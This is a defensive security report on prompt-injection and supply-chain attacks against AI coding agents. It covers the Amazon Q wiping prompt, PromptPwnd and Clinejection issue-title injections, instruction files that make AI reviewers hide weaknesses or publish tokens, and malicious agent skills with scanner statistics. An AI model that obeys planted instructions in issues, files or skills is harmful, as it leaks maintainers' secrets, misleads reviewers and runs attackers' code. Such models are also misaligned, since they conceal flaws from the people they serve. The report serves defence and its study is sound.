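The poisoned version was the current one for about 31 hours. TechTarget's *What Amazon Q prompt injection reveals about AI security* reports that, according to an Amazon spokesperson, staff found the prompt by inspecting the code. The spokesperson did not explain why this took several days.

People often describe the incident as a pull request that a careless reviewer approved. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reported that the attacker claimed to have simply submitted a pull request and then planted the code. The Stack quoted the AWS commentator Corey Quinn as saying, "A hacker submitted a PR. It got merged."

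AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) instead reports that the attacker used an access token (a password for programs) that had more permissions than it needed. The token belonged to the project's set-up in CodeBuild, an AWS service that builds and tests software automatically. Building a stranger's pull request runs the stranger's code, which could copy the token from the build machine's memory (AWS, 2025). This token allowed changes to the repository, so its holder could add code directly.

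The attacker therefore didn't need a reviewer's approval, and there is no evidence that anyone gave it. A pull request was probably still involved, because AWS says the attacker used this technique to steal the token. That would fit the attacker's claim to have received "admin credentials on a silver platter" after a pull request in late June.

Nobody outside AWS seems to have found that pull request. Zenity Labs searched GH Archive for the account's activity in the repository in June and found none. mbgsec (2025), the blog that first published the timeline, found no deleted pull requests from that month either. The attacker may have used another account. The Stack also describes how an attacker could hide the theft by adding the malicious code to a harmless pull request and removing it once the build has run. It reported that AWS appeared to be deleting pull requests and other traces of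 the attacker's activity.

### Why the Amazon Q prompt did not run

The attacker's code was supposed to start Amazon Q's command-line tool, give it the prompt and approve every action in advance. Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* explains that the code ran on users' computers when VS Code loaded the extension, but a syntax error stopped it from calling the tool, so the prompt never reached the model.

AWS initially said the incident had not affected end users, according to iTnews' *Code syntax error prevented hacked AWS AI dev extension from running*. It later acknowledged distributing the malicious code, but said a syntax error had prevented any changes to customers' systems. Quinn doubted that AWS could know this, because the prompt told the agent to record its deletions in a file on the user's machine. But AWS based its conclusion on reading the code, which is good evidence if the error made the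 call impossible.

The attacker claimed to have disabled the prompt on purpose to embarrass Amazon, and nobody has proved or disproved this. Users were lucky either way because, as the attacker pointed out, the same access would have allowed real deletion commands or an infostealer, neither of which would have needed a model to follow a prompt.

### A second way into AWS's repositories

After the incident, AWS made it harder to read tokens from a build machine's memory and advised customers not to build strangers' pull requests automatically. A month later, researchers showed that some of AWS's own projects were still exposed. Wiz's *CodeBreach* describes four AWS repositories that were meant to build pull requests only from a list of approved users, but a mistake in the filter let certain newly created accounts through.

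Wiz's researchers submitted a pull request that fixed a real bug but also added a package designed to steal a token. They took the token from a process that AWS's earlier fix had missed. It gave them full control of AWS's software development kit for JavaScript, which Wiz says is present in 66% of cloud environments.

Wiz reported the problem on 25 August 2025, and AWS corrected the filters within 48 hours. AWS (2026) says, based on its logs, that nobody else had used the flaw. Projects can now require a maintainer's approval before CodeBuild builds a pull request, which Wiz considers safer than trying to protect the token during the build.

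### How a stranger's post can leak a secret

AI agents give attackers a way to get into a project without writing code. GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, runs a project's *workflows*, which are lists of steps that start when something happens in the repository. A workflow might test each pull request or label each new issue. AI companies offer ready-made components, called actions, that add an agent to a workflow. In September 2026, about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub mentioned Anthropic's action, 2,200 mentioned OpenAI's and 1,600 mentioned Google's, according to *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026).

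A workflow that sorts issues can leak a password as follows:

1. A stranger opens an issue that looks like a bug report but contains an instruction to the agent.
2. GitHub starts the workflow on a temporary machine. The machine holds a token for the repository and a key that pays for the AI model.
3. The workflow copies the issue's title and text into the agent's prompt, next to the maintainer's instructions.
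4. The model treats the stranger's instruction as part of the job.
5. The agent uses a tool that it really needs, such as the one for editing issues, to write the token into the public issue.
6. The stranger reads the token there and uses it before it expires.

*PromptPwnd* (Daelman, December 2025) reported that this attack worked against the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. Daelman's employer, the security company Aikido, tested it in a private copy of the repository with dummy passwords. The agent could run only four commands, three of them for viewing, editing and commenting on issues, but that was enough to publish the passwords. Google fixed its workflow within four days. Aikido found the same pattern at at least five Fortune 500 companies.

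Whether a project is exposed depends heavily on its settings.

| Action | What makes it dangerous |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code action | `allowed_non_write_users: "*"`, which lets anyone start the agent. By default, only people who can change the repository can do so. |
| OpenAI's Codex action | `allow-users: "*"`, combined with a weaker `safety-strategy` than the default. |
| Google's Gemini CLI action | A workflow that any user can start. The action originally had no default limit on who could do this. |
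| GitHub's AI Inference | `enable-github-mcp: true`, which lets the model act on GitHub with the project's token. |

Daelman warns that with the Claude setting, an attacker can almost always obtain a privileged token. Leaving the issue's text out of the prompt doesn't solve the problem, because Claude may fetch the issue with its own tools.

### The Cline release

Cline is an open-source coding agent with about five million installations. On 21 December 2025, just over two weeks after Aikido's warning, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude answered new issues. They used the setting that lets anyone start Claude, and they allowed it to run commands.

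Security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the flaw within days. Khan's *Clinejection* describes how an attacker could get from an issue to a malicious release:

1. The attacker opens an issue with an instruction in the title, and Claude installs a package as told. The package's code then runs on the workflow's machine.
2. The token on that machine can read the repository and edit issues, but it can't change Cline's code. The attacker instead plants altered files in the cache, a store of downloaded components that the project's workflows share.
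3. At night, the workflow that publishes Cline's test versions loads the altered files. The attacker's code now runs next to the publishing tokens and can copy them.
4. The tokens for test versions also work for ordinary releases, so the attacker can send an update to every user.

Claude ran the planted code in all of Khan's tests on a copy of the repository. Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried again three times without getting a substantive reply. He published it on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within half an hour.

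Cline then replaced its publishing tokens, but deleted the wrong one for npm. The next day, someone wrote anonymously to Khan, claiming to have working tokens. Khan passed this on, and Cline assured him that all the old tokens were invalid. On 17 February, somebody used the old npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool.

Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) reports that the only addition was an instruction to install OpenClaw, the legitimate agent described in the section on agent stores. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. Its editor extensions were unaffected. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) passes on an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. The number of machines may be lower, since one machine can download a package several times.

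The route is also less certain than the headline suggests. Khan saw signs that someone had tampered with Cline's cache between 31 January and 3 February, before he published, but he couldn't tell whether they had got in through an issue. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* attributes the theft to a bug hunter who found Khan's test before it was published and used the same prompt injection. This is the most likely explanation. The Hacker News (2026) also presents the flaw as a development of PromptPwnd.

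Cline has since removed its AI issue workflows and stopped using the cache in workflows that publish releases. It also replaced its permanent npm tokens with credentials tied to a particular workflow run.

### How many projects have the flaw

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, searched for these vulnerabilities in 13,392 workflows that use AI. Their program flagged 519, and the researchers checked these by hand and judged 496 exploitable, just under 4% of all the workflows. The attacker could use the title or text of an issue in 86.5% of the exploitable cases, and that of a pull request in 10.1%.

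In 84.5% of these workflows, a later step used the model's answer, which creates a risk that limits on the agent's tools would not remove. For example, a model reads an issue and suggests labels, and an ordinary script then applies them. If an attacker can control the answer and the script puts it into a command without checking it, the attacker may be able to run code even though the model has no tools.

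The 496 flaws vary widely in severity. An attacker who can only make a workflow add the wrong label causes a nuisance, but 61.9% of the cases involved running commands or other tools. The researchers reviewed the workflows without attacking live projects, so some of the attacks might fail in practice.

OpenAI acknowledged a flaw in the workflow that labels issues for Codex. Google fixed one in the example workflow it offered to users of its action, and OWASP fixed one in its mobile security guide. Two flaws received public identifiers, CVE-2026-44246 in the medical imaging tool nnU-Net and CVE-2026-42848 in XTuner. Seven of the 26 flaws that maintainers replied about were in files called `summary.yml`, so many projects had probably copied the same template.

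Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* also found widespread mistakes in public workflows and ways around some of the restrictions on who can start an agent. Maintainers who use these restrictions should therefore keep the action up to date.

### Instruction files inside a pull request

An attacker can mislead an AI reviewer more effectively by adding an instruction file to a pull request than by putting instructions in its description. The review workflow usually downloads the project with the proposed change already applied. If the change adds a CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md file, the agent loads it automatically, as it would in any repository, and treats it as guidance from the project, even though no maintainer has accepted it yet.

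Isbarov and colleagues tested attacks on AI code review by running real workflows in temporary repositories. One pull request added a security module with a deliberate weakness, along with a CLAUDE.md file that told reviewers to leave such code to another team. Claude didn't mention the weakness in its review, but reported it when the file was absent. In other tests, an instruction file made the agent publish a token in its review.

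Both kinds of attack worked on seven of the nine models tested when the instructions were in such a file. Excluding one attack that only increased the AI bill, attacks placed in the text of a pull request or issue worked on only three models. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted the instruction files as well, so a better model can help. The researchers did not test the newer successors to these two models. They also ran each attack only five times, and five failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of up to 43%. The two attacks they repeated on GitLab and Hugging Face, which also host code, worked there too.

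A human reviewer can make a similar mistake with a text-only change. David Strauss of the web company Pantheon told TechTarget that almost anything in a project could now affect how its software behaves, and maintainers should be careful even with changes that contain no code. An extra paragraph in AGENTS.md looks like documentation, but after the merge it becomes an instruction to the agent of every developer who works on the project.

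### Later cases in 2026

In July, Noma Security disclosed a flaw in GitHub's Agentic Workflows. Levi's *GitLost* showed that someone with no account in an organisation could post an issue in its public repository and make the workflow's agent reveal data from the organisation's private repositories. *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) adds that the agent needed read access across the whole organisation, and that nobody had confirmed a real attack.

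Criminals also attack workflows that don't use AI. On 1 September, somebody posted at least 83 issues, pull requests and comments in 61 public repositories, most of them within 43 minutes. Each contained a hidden command that would run if a workflow inserted the text directly into a script (Owen, 2026, *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means*). Radware, the security company that found the posts, saw evidence that the command had run in two cases. The campaign shows that an attacker can try many projects at once with little effort. Attackers could post prompts for AI agents in the same way.

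### Rules for a project's workflows

Telling the agent to ignore planted instructions is not enough, because the attacker is trying to mislead the same model that has to follow that warning. Wang and colleagues found such warnings in many vulnerable workflows. The following rules work better because most of them don't depend on the model.

1. Treat instruction files as code. Changes to AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, skills, prompts, workflows and release scripts should need approval from named maintainers. GitHub can enforce this with a CODEOWNERS file and a protected main branch. The protection must also cover automated accounts. The person who attacked Amazon Q changed the main branch directly with a stolen token, and Matt Moore of the security company Chainguard told TechTarget that branch protection or signed changes might have prevented it.

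2. Decide who can start a workflow. A stranger's pull request should wait for a maintainer's approval before the project builds it or gives it to an agent. For issues, a maintainer can start the agent by adding a label. Before approving, the maintainer should look at any changes to instruction files, build scripts and dependencies, because approval exposes the project to whatever they contain.

3. Keep secrets out of workflows that strangers can start. On GitHub, the `pull_request` trigger withholds the project's stored secrets from pull requests sent from outside copies of the repository, while `pull_request_target` makes them available. Setting `persist-credentials: false` stops the download step from leaving the repository token in a file where the agent can find it. The agent still needs a key for its AI model, so that key should have a spending limit. Workflows that publish releases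 should run separately and should not use a shared cache.

4. Limit every token. It should work for one repository, allow only what the workflow needs and expire quickly. Test versions need their own publishing account, since Cline's test tokens could also publish ordinary releases.

5. Let AI reviewers comment but not act. They shouldn't run commands, edit files, merge changes or publish anything. It is safer still if a separate script posts the comment after checking it, or accepts only labels from a fixed list. The reviewer should use instruction files from the main branch and ignore those in the pull request. Its approval should never count towards a merge, because a misled reviewer can call dangerous code safe without using any tools.

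6. Give researchers a private way to report flaws, and read what they send. Cline left Khan's report unanswered for more than five weeks. Of the 187 previously unknown cases that Wang and colleagues gave priority, 102 were in repositories without a private reporting channel. If a token may have leaked, the maintainer should check that the old one no longer works. Cline relied on a management page that didn't show the exposed token.

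### The cost to volunteers and newcomers

Maintainers began using AI agents partly because they had more issues and pull requests than they could handle. Most of these rules return some of that work to them. Isbarov and colleagues measured part of this drawback by testing several protections on nine attacks and five ordinary review jobs.

| Protection | Attacks that still worked, out of 9 | Ordinary jobs that still worked, out of 5 |
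|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| `persist-credentials: false` | 6 | 5 |
| Fewer tools for the agent | 5 | 4 |
| Removing all `.md` files before the review | 3 | 4 |
| The three measures above together | 2 | 4 |
| Advice only, with no power to merge | 9 | 4 |
| Automatic review only for trusted contributors | 0 | 4 |
| The first three measures plus the limit to trusted contributors | 0 | 3 |

The advice-only row makes that setup look worse than it is. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent leaked a secret or gave a misleading review, and a reviewer that can only comment may still do both. Without the power to merge, it cannot accept the attacker's code by itself, but a maintainer who merges the code because the AI found no problems loses that protection.

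Restricting automatic review to trusted contributors stopped all nine attacks, but only because all nine came from outsiders. It doesn't protect against a poisoned instruction file that the project has already accepted. Newcomers, who may need a quick answer most, also have to wait until a volunteer has time, instead of getting comments within minutes as regular contributors do, and some will give up. Requiring approval before each build causes a similar delay, since newcomers can't see whether the project's tests pass until someone approves the build.

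Requiring named reviewers is also difficult for small projects, because a sole maintainer has nobody else to ask. That maintainer can at least put changes to instruction files in a separate pull request and reread them the next day. The `persist-credentials` setting takes one line and had no downside in the tests, so any project that doesn't need the stored token should use it. A project that can't follow the other rules should not let an agent start automatically on strangers' posts. The maintainer can still run one by hand, without the project's secrets, on posts that seem worth the time.

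## Checking an item before use, and how many turn out malicious

A user, maintainer or company can check a stranger's prompt, skill or repository before using or accepting it. Every kind of check misses some malicious items and flags some harmless ones. How likely a flagged item is to be malicious depends partly on how common malicious items are. Published estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from 0.16% to about 17%, mostly because researchers counted different things at different times.

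### Three kinds of check

The simplest scanners look for known patterns. Antivirus engines compare an item's files with known malware, and other programs search its text and code for risky commands, exposed passwords or links to untrusted sites. These checks take little enough computing to run on every item in a store, but a match reveals little about the author's purpose. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined false alarms from Cisco's Skill Scanner. The scanner had flagged a harmless Python function that shares its name with a riskier one, made-up passwords in test files, and routine commands for clearing temporary files.

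A language model can instead read the text and assess its purpose. It may detect that a skill for drafting emails also tells the agent to copy in an outside address, even if the wording is polite and the skill contains no code. This matters because, according to VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), 62% of the 6,637 malicious skills the company identified relied on plain-language instructions rather than malicious code.

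The drawback is that the model has to read the malicious text, which may be written to influence its judgement. One of VirusTotal's samples contained a note to AI reviewers claiming that the skill had passed an audit and asking them to approve it. Such a note is a sign that the skill may be malicious.

The third kind of check is to run the item in a sandbox that contains decoy credentials, such as fake keys for a cloud service. The tester records which files the item opens and where it connects. If it sends a fake key to an unknown server, there is little doubt that it is malicious. This check provides the strongest evidence of the three, but it takes the most work and covers only what the item did during the test.

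ClawHub checks skills using pattern matching and model-based reading. Three scanners examine each skill. An OpenAI model then considers their results and information about where the skill came from, and gives a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, gives the results for 67,453 public skills as of 31 May 2026.

| Scanner | What it mainly examines | Flagged, of all skills | Flagged, of the 206 with a malicious verdict | Flagged, of those with a clean verdict |
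|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Files and web addresses, compared with known malware | 7.7% | 72.8% | 4.4% |
| Static analysis | Risky patterns in text and code | 6.6% | 12.6% | 3.2% |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector | Instructions and permissions, partly read by a model | 48.7% | 6.8% | 32.7% |

At least one of the three scanners flagged 35,600 of the skills. Of these, 81.9% were flagged by just one scanner, and only 468 skills were flagged by all three. Koc and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the scanners examining different things, and conclude that no store should rely on a single scanner.

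That conclusion is sound, but two figures in the table are easy to misread. SkillSpector scored only 6.8% because it had no result for 192 of the 206 malicious skills; it flagged all 14 of the others. VirusTotal's 72.8% is not an independent score, because the model that gives the verdict receives VirusTotal's result as input.

### The search that confirmed 157 malicious skills

Liu and colleagues combined all three kinds of check with human review:

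1. In January 2026, they collected 98,380 skills from two catalogues, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, which mainly list skills in public GitHub repositories.
2. They searched every SKILL.md file and script for 14 suspicious patterns, and had the model GPT-5.2 read the instructions for attempts to override the user, conceal directions or push the agent into unsafe actions. This left 4,287 suspects, or 4.4%.
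3. They ran all the suspects in sandboxes with fake keys, several times each and with different inputs. Of these, 762 did something that called for a closer look, such as contacting a server that the documentation didn't mention.
4. Two researchers separately reviewed the 762, comparing what each skill did with what it claimed to do. They confirmed a skill as malicious only if both rated it at least "probable". That left 157, or 0.16% of the original collection.

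About four in five of the skills that behaved suspiciously in the sandbox were therefore not confirmed as malicious. Most of these were legitimate tools for jobs such as testing security or managing passwords, and they look like attacks because they do some of the same things.

The catalogues removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them. This supports the findings, although the maintainers had the researchers' evidence when they decided.

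The 157 skills contained 632 separate weaknesses, of which 532 (84.2%) were in SKILL.md, 8.5% were in scripts, and the rest were in settings and other files. A scanner that opened only the scripts would therefore have missed most of the evidence. The most common weakness was a command to download and run outside code, and many of these commands were in SKILL.md, as they were in the ClawHavoc campaign. The 84.2% figure is therefore not the share of attacks that worked by persuading a model.

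One publisher was behind 85 of the malicious skills, or 54.1%. Each posed as an integration for a different brand, across 15 industries. All 85 shared 26 identical lines, including a promise never to transmit the user's credentials, next to a command that installed a program from the attacker's server. This publisher also accounts for 370 of the 632 weaknesses, so the 84.2% figure largely reflects a template used by one person or group. Without those 85 skills, the share of malicious skills falls to about 0.07%.

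Liu and colleagues divide most of the attacks into two types. In 110 skills, the attack was mainly meant to run outside code and steal data. In 16, the instructions were meant to take control of the agent, for example by forbidding it to ask the user for permission. Only eight skills combined the two methods. A program that monitors code may catch only the first type, and a model that reads instructions may catch only the second. The split would be less sharp without the large publisher, since most of its skills were of the first type.

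For someone checking a single skill, it is more useful to know that 115 of the 157 did something their descriptions gave no hint of. One was a copy of a legitimate skill for PowerPoint files, with three lines added to the original 484. The added lines were instructions for the agent to run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's files to a stranger's server. A reader could easily miss those lines, but a program that compares the two files would find them immediately.

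### Why 157 is a minimum

The researchers ran only the 4,287 suspicious skills, so they would have missed any malicious skill among the other 94,093. The sandbox runs were also short and could not recreate every situation in which a skill might act.

To estimate how many attacks they had missed, the researchers reviewed 413 of the 4,130 suspects they had not confirmed. Eight were attacks the sandbox had failed to reveal, which would mean roughly 80 in the whole group. Another 20 were legitimate security tools. The remaining 385, or 93.2%, contained what the researchers call dormant triggers, which might have acted under conditions the test did not create.

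If all of those skills were malicious, the total would be about 4,100, or 4% of the collection instead of 0.16%. That seems too high, because Liu and colleagues describe most of the 605 skills they rejected after the sandbox stage as harmless. About 60 of the 413 skills in the sample should have come from that group, so the sample should have contained more than 20 harmless skills. The paper does not resolve this discrepancy. The 157 malicious skills are a well-supported minimum, but the study gives no reliable maximum.

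The collection is also already dated. When the researchers repeated it later in 2026, they found 12.6 times as many skills.

### Why published rates run from 0.16% to 17%

| Count | When | What the researchers examined | Malicious | Share | What "malicious" meant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | January 2026 | 98,380 skills in two catalogues | 157 | 0.16% | Harmful behaviour in a sandbox, confirmed by two people |
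| Koi Security | 1 February 2026 | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub | 341 | 11.9% | Identified by a researcher with an agent's help |
| Bitdefender | First week of February 2026 | OpenClaw skills | Not given | About 17% | "Malicious behavior" in the company's analysis |
| Snyk | Early February 2026 | 3,984 skills, mostly from ClawHub | 76 | 1.9% | Flagged by a scanner, then confirmed by a person |
| ESET | To May 2026 | About 900,000 skills | Over 3,000 | 0.3% | Flagged as malicious by the company |
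| Koc and colleagues | 31 May 2026 | 67,453 skills on ClawHub | 206 | 0.3% | Automated verdict |

The two highest rates, from Koi Security's audit and Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?*, come from the same store in the same week. Both covered OpenClaw skills at the height of the ClawHavoc campaign, when the store was still small. Without the 335 skills that Koi Security attributed to that campaign, six of the remaining 2,522 in its audit were malicious (0.24%), close to the rates that others found in much larger collections.

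How many items count as malicious depends as much on the definition as on the date. Snyk (2026) published its results under a headline about "1467 Malicious Payloads", but 1,467 is the number of skills with any security issue, 36.8% of those examined. Many of these issues are careless or risky rather than hostile, such as asking for a password in an unsafe way or reading webpages that a stranger could have altered. The company's scanner found a critical problem in 534 skills (13.4%), and its staff confirmed 76 (1.9%) as malicious. People quote all three percentages from this scan.

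The 76 is also a minimum, because Snyk's staff lacked the time to review everything the scanner had flagged, according to the technical report on the same scan, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026). The scan's detector for suspicious downloads flagged 10.9% of ClawHub's skills. That is close to Koi Security's 11.9%, so the detector was probably picking up much of the same campaign.

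ClawHub's automated review rated 37.8% of the store's skills as suspicious in May but only 0.3% as malicious. One of the skills rated suspicious was a remote control for Roku televisions, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer. It did what it claimed, but it also accepted commands through channels that its documentation didn't properly explain.

Even a skill judged malicious may not endanger the person who installs it. One such skill openly helped agents get past websites' defences against bots. A store has good reason to refuse a tool like that, but people who install it get what they expect.

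Growth in the number of malicious skills can also be misleading. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) gives ESET's totals as about 25,000 suspicious skills and more than 3,000 malicious ones. According to Paubox, the malicious total grew fivefold between March and May, from around 600. But the number of skills scanned rose from 60,000 to nearly 900,000 over the same period, so the malicious share fell from about 1% to a third of 1%.

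The table omits VirusTotal's October study because it covers skills submitted to VirusTotal rather than skills in a store. Of the 35,878 skills VirusTotal had received, 6,637 (18.5%) were malicious. People often submit a file because they already distrust it, so there is no reason to expect the same rate among skills in a store's catalogue.

Many of these counts come from companies that sell protection against malicious skills, and a high number helps their sales. Koc and Erichsen work for the foundation behind OpenClaw, so they have an interest in a low number, while their four co-authors work for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners. Even so, the three largest counts all give rates between 0.1% and 0.4%, which is a reasonable starting estimate for a big catalogue that isn't under attack. A small, open store under attack can have a rate fifty times higher. None of these rates applies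 to marketplace prompts or repositories.

### What an alert is worth

Suppose a company scans 10,000 skills with a scanner that catches 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 4.4% of good ones. The 90% is an assumption. The 4.4% comes from ClawHub, where VirusTotal flagged that share of the skills with a clean verdict.

If 0.16% of the 10,000 skills are malicious, as in the study by Liu and colleagues, that is 16 skills. The scanner catches about 14 of them and wrongly flags 4.4% of the 9,984 good skills, which is about 439. The company gets about 450 alerts, and only 3% of them are for malicious skills.

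In general, if *p* is the share of skills that are malicious, *c* the share of malicious skills that the scanner catches and *f* the share of good skills that it wrongly flags, then

share of alerts that are real = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The table applies this to three of the published rates.

| Malicious skills | Caught | False alarms | Alerts that are real | Chance that a skill that passes is malicious |
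|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% (16 of 10,000) | 14 | 439 | 3% | 1 in 6,000 |
| 0.3% (30 of 10,000) | 27 | 439 | 6% | 1 in 3,200 |
| 12% (1,200 of 10,000) | 1,080 | 387 | 74% | 1 in 70 |

A flag from the same scanner is very weak evidence of malice in a quiet catalogue but fairly strong evidence in a store under attack. A clean result is more reliable in the quiet catalogue, where almost any skill that passes is safe, mostly because almost every skill there was safe to begin with. In the store under attack, 120 malicious skills pass the scan.

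Catching more malicious skills would hardly improve the first row, because even a scanner that missed none would produce 16 real alerts and 439 false ones. For half of the alerts to be real, the scanner would have to wrongly flag only about one good skill in 700, instead of one in 23.

ClawHub's data are close to this calculation. VirusTotal gave verdicts on 5,225 skills there and rated 150 (2.9%) malicious, 62% suspicious and 35% clean. The comparison is rough because the verdicts are automated and some suspicious skills may be real attacks.

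Skill Scanner did worse in the study by Liu and colleagues, who put the share of its alerts that were real at no more than 1.1%, even on the generous assumption that it caught all 157 malicious skills. (They also write that it gave 10.7% of skills a critical rating, which would make the share about 1.5%.)

Running more scanners can add many false alarms while catching few additional malicious skills. On ClawHub, VirusTotal alone flagged 150 of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict and 1,847 of those with a clean one. At least one of the three scanners flagged 156 of the skills with a malicious verdict and 15,273 of those with a clean one. The three together might have caught more malicious skills if SkillSpector had produced results for more of them, but the extra false alarms would remain.

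How much false alarms matter depends on who receives them. A store that deletes every flagged skill will anger hundreds of honest authors, and a company that investigates every alert needs staff to do it. A person choosing between five similar skills can drop the one with a serious alert. The skill they reject will usually be harmless, but they lose almost nothing by choosing another.

### How well newer detectors do

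Developers of newer detectors report much better results. Snyk's tool combines fixed rules with several language models. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues write that its detectors for critical problems caught 90 to 100% of the 76 confirmed malicious skills and flagged none of the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh. Liu and colleagues tested their own tool, which combines pattern matching with sandbox runs, on 150 malicious and 150 harmless skills. Of the skills it classed as malicious, 99.6% were.

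Both tests were easier than real use. Snyk's staff found the 76 malicious skills by reviewing what the scanner had flagged, so the test could not include any malicious skill that the scanner had missed. Popular skills are the least likely to cause a false alarm, and finding no false alarms in 100 of them is still compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, the company with 10,000 skills would have about 300 false alarms to deal with.

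Liu and colleagues' test had a similar problem. They took their 150 malicious skills from the 157 that their method had already confirmed as malicious, and their harmless ones from skills that had matched no suspicious pattern. The test therefore left out the password managers and security tools that are hardest to tell from malware. The result shows that the method separates clear cases well, but not how it would perform on new uploads.

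A fairer test needs malicious skills that the detector's makers did not select. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) offers a shared set of malicious skills verified by running them, which should make detectors easier to compare on equal terms. Even a good score on it would not guarantee protection against new attacks, because attackers can change their methods. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 found five harmful skills on ClawHub that the store's screening had not blocked.

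### An order of checks

It makes sense to begin with the quick checks, because many items will fail one of them and need no further work.

1. Write down what the item needs. One sentence is enough, and it should come before the user reads the author's explanation.

2. Save one copy for all the later checks and find out who published it. If the item resembles a well-known one, the user should compare it with the publisher's original in a program that highlights differences. This would have exposed the altered PowerPoint skill.

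3. Scan it. The store may already show results, and the user can run another scanner of a different kind. A serious alert is enough reason to choose an alternative if there is one. If there isn't, the alert shows where to look first. A clean result only means moving on to the next check.

4. Read every file as raw text, down to the last line. This works more often than people might expect. In most of VirusTotal's malicious skills, the harmful instruction or code was in plain view, although often worded to look routine. Only 90 of the 6,637, or 1.4%, concealed it from someone reading the file normally, and VirusTotal considers that a minimum. For a long item, a model without tools can list the commands, web addresses and files that the text mentions, but the user should use the list as a guide to the text and not as a substitute for it.

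5. Run it in a sandbox with decoys, on several realistic tasks. The tester should then compare what the item did with the sentence from the first step.

A prompt that goes into a chatbot without tools, memory or private documents usually needs only the first and fourth checks. An item that runs code, or that will have access to email, money or passwords, needs all five. Someone who can't set up a sandbox should keep such an item away from anything important.

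The rule is to stop checking and reject an item at the first thing its stated purpose doesn't explain, such as an unfamiliar address, a request for a key, a file the user can't read or an order to keep something from the user. The user only has to decide whether to install the item, and doesn't need to prove that its author meant harm. Liu and colleagues needed a sandbox and two reviewers for each skill to prove that, because they were going to accuse someone. The item's author may have a good explanation, but the item should stay out until the user can confirm that explanation in the files. A maintainer can apply the same rule to a pull request by asking the contributor to remove the unexplained part.

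Checking also stops being worthwhile once it has taken longer than writing a replacement would. If the item passes every check, more scans of the same kind will mostly produce false alarms, and the time is better spent limiting what the item can access.

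## Items that change after they have been approved

A user can do every check in the previous section, correctly approve a harmless skill and still end up running a malicious one, because the version the agent loads a month later may differ from the one the user approved.

### How the change gets in

| What changes | Example | Does fixing the version help? |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher releases an update | Cloned skills that later began to steal passwords | Yes, until the user accepts the update |
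| A webpage that the item tells the agent to follow | AIR's landing page skill | No, because the item itself stays the same |
| The copy that reaches the user's machine | Plugin4Shell | Only if the agent checks what it received |

The user may not notice an update. Plugins for coding agents can combine skills, commands, scripts and connections to MCP servers. Red Hat (2026) warns that updates to Claude Code plugins have no fixed version and no content hash (a fingerprint that changes if any file changes). Someone who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever is in the main version of the repository at that moment.

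An item can also tell the agent to fetch instructions from a web address whenever it runs, as one ClawHub skill did to get its recommendations. Whoever controls the address can change the instructions for every user at once. The item's files and version history stay the same, so comparing versions won't show the change.

Finally, the installed copy may not be the one that somebody approved. In Orca Security's tests, described in the section on agent stores, a new skill silently replaced an installed skill of the same name. An agent can also fetch the wrong version by mistake.

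### The AIR test

On 22 June 2026, the security company AIR published an experiment with a skill that depended on an outside page. The skill, `brand-landingpage`, interviewed users about their brand and then designed a webpage with Google's tool Stitch. The Hacker News (2026) describes how the test worked:

1. AIR submitted the skill in a pull request to a GitHub repository of 156 skills. A maintainer merged it after a few days. The repository had about 36,000 stars, which users give to projects they like, so the new skill looked popular from the start.
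2. The skill told the agent to install Stitch's software by following the documentation at a certain address. AIR owned the address, but at first it led to Google's real documentation. Every scanner AIR tried rated the skill safe.
3. AIR advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.
4. Once enough people had installed it, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

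In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) found no malicious line in the skill. Its instructions to the agent were to treat the documentation as the "ground truth", to install the software if it was missing, and not to bother the user with technicalities. Hoppe points out that an honest author might write the same instructions for a new tool that changes often.

Hoppe also argues that people who didn't already know Stitch's real address had no chance of noticing the attack, but a reviewer could have looked up Stitch on Google's website and seen that the skill used a different domain. Opening the link would not have been enough, since it led to the real documentation. A sandbox run before the swap would have shown only a visit to an unfamiliar address.

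Outsiders can confirm some of AIR's account, but not the number of agents it reached.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A popular repository accepted the skill | The pull request and its review are public on GitHub |
| The skill contained no malicious code and linked to a domain that wasn't Google's | Anyone could read the file, which was still online on 23 September |
| Scanners that read only the submitted files can miss such attacks | Researchers at another company, Trail of Bits, had already got past several of the same scanners |
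| AIR later changed the page | AIR's word; the pull request can't show what an outside page contained |
| The skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts | AIR's word |
| AIR could have taken full control of all of them | AIR's word |

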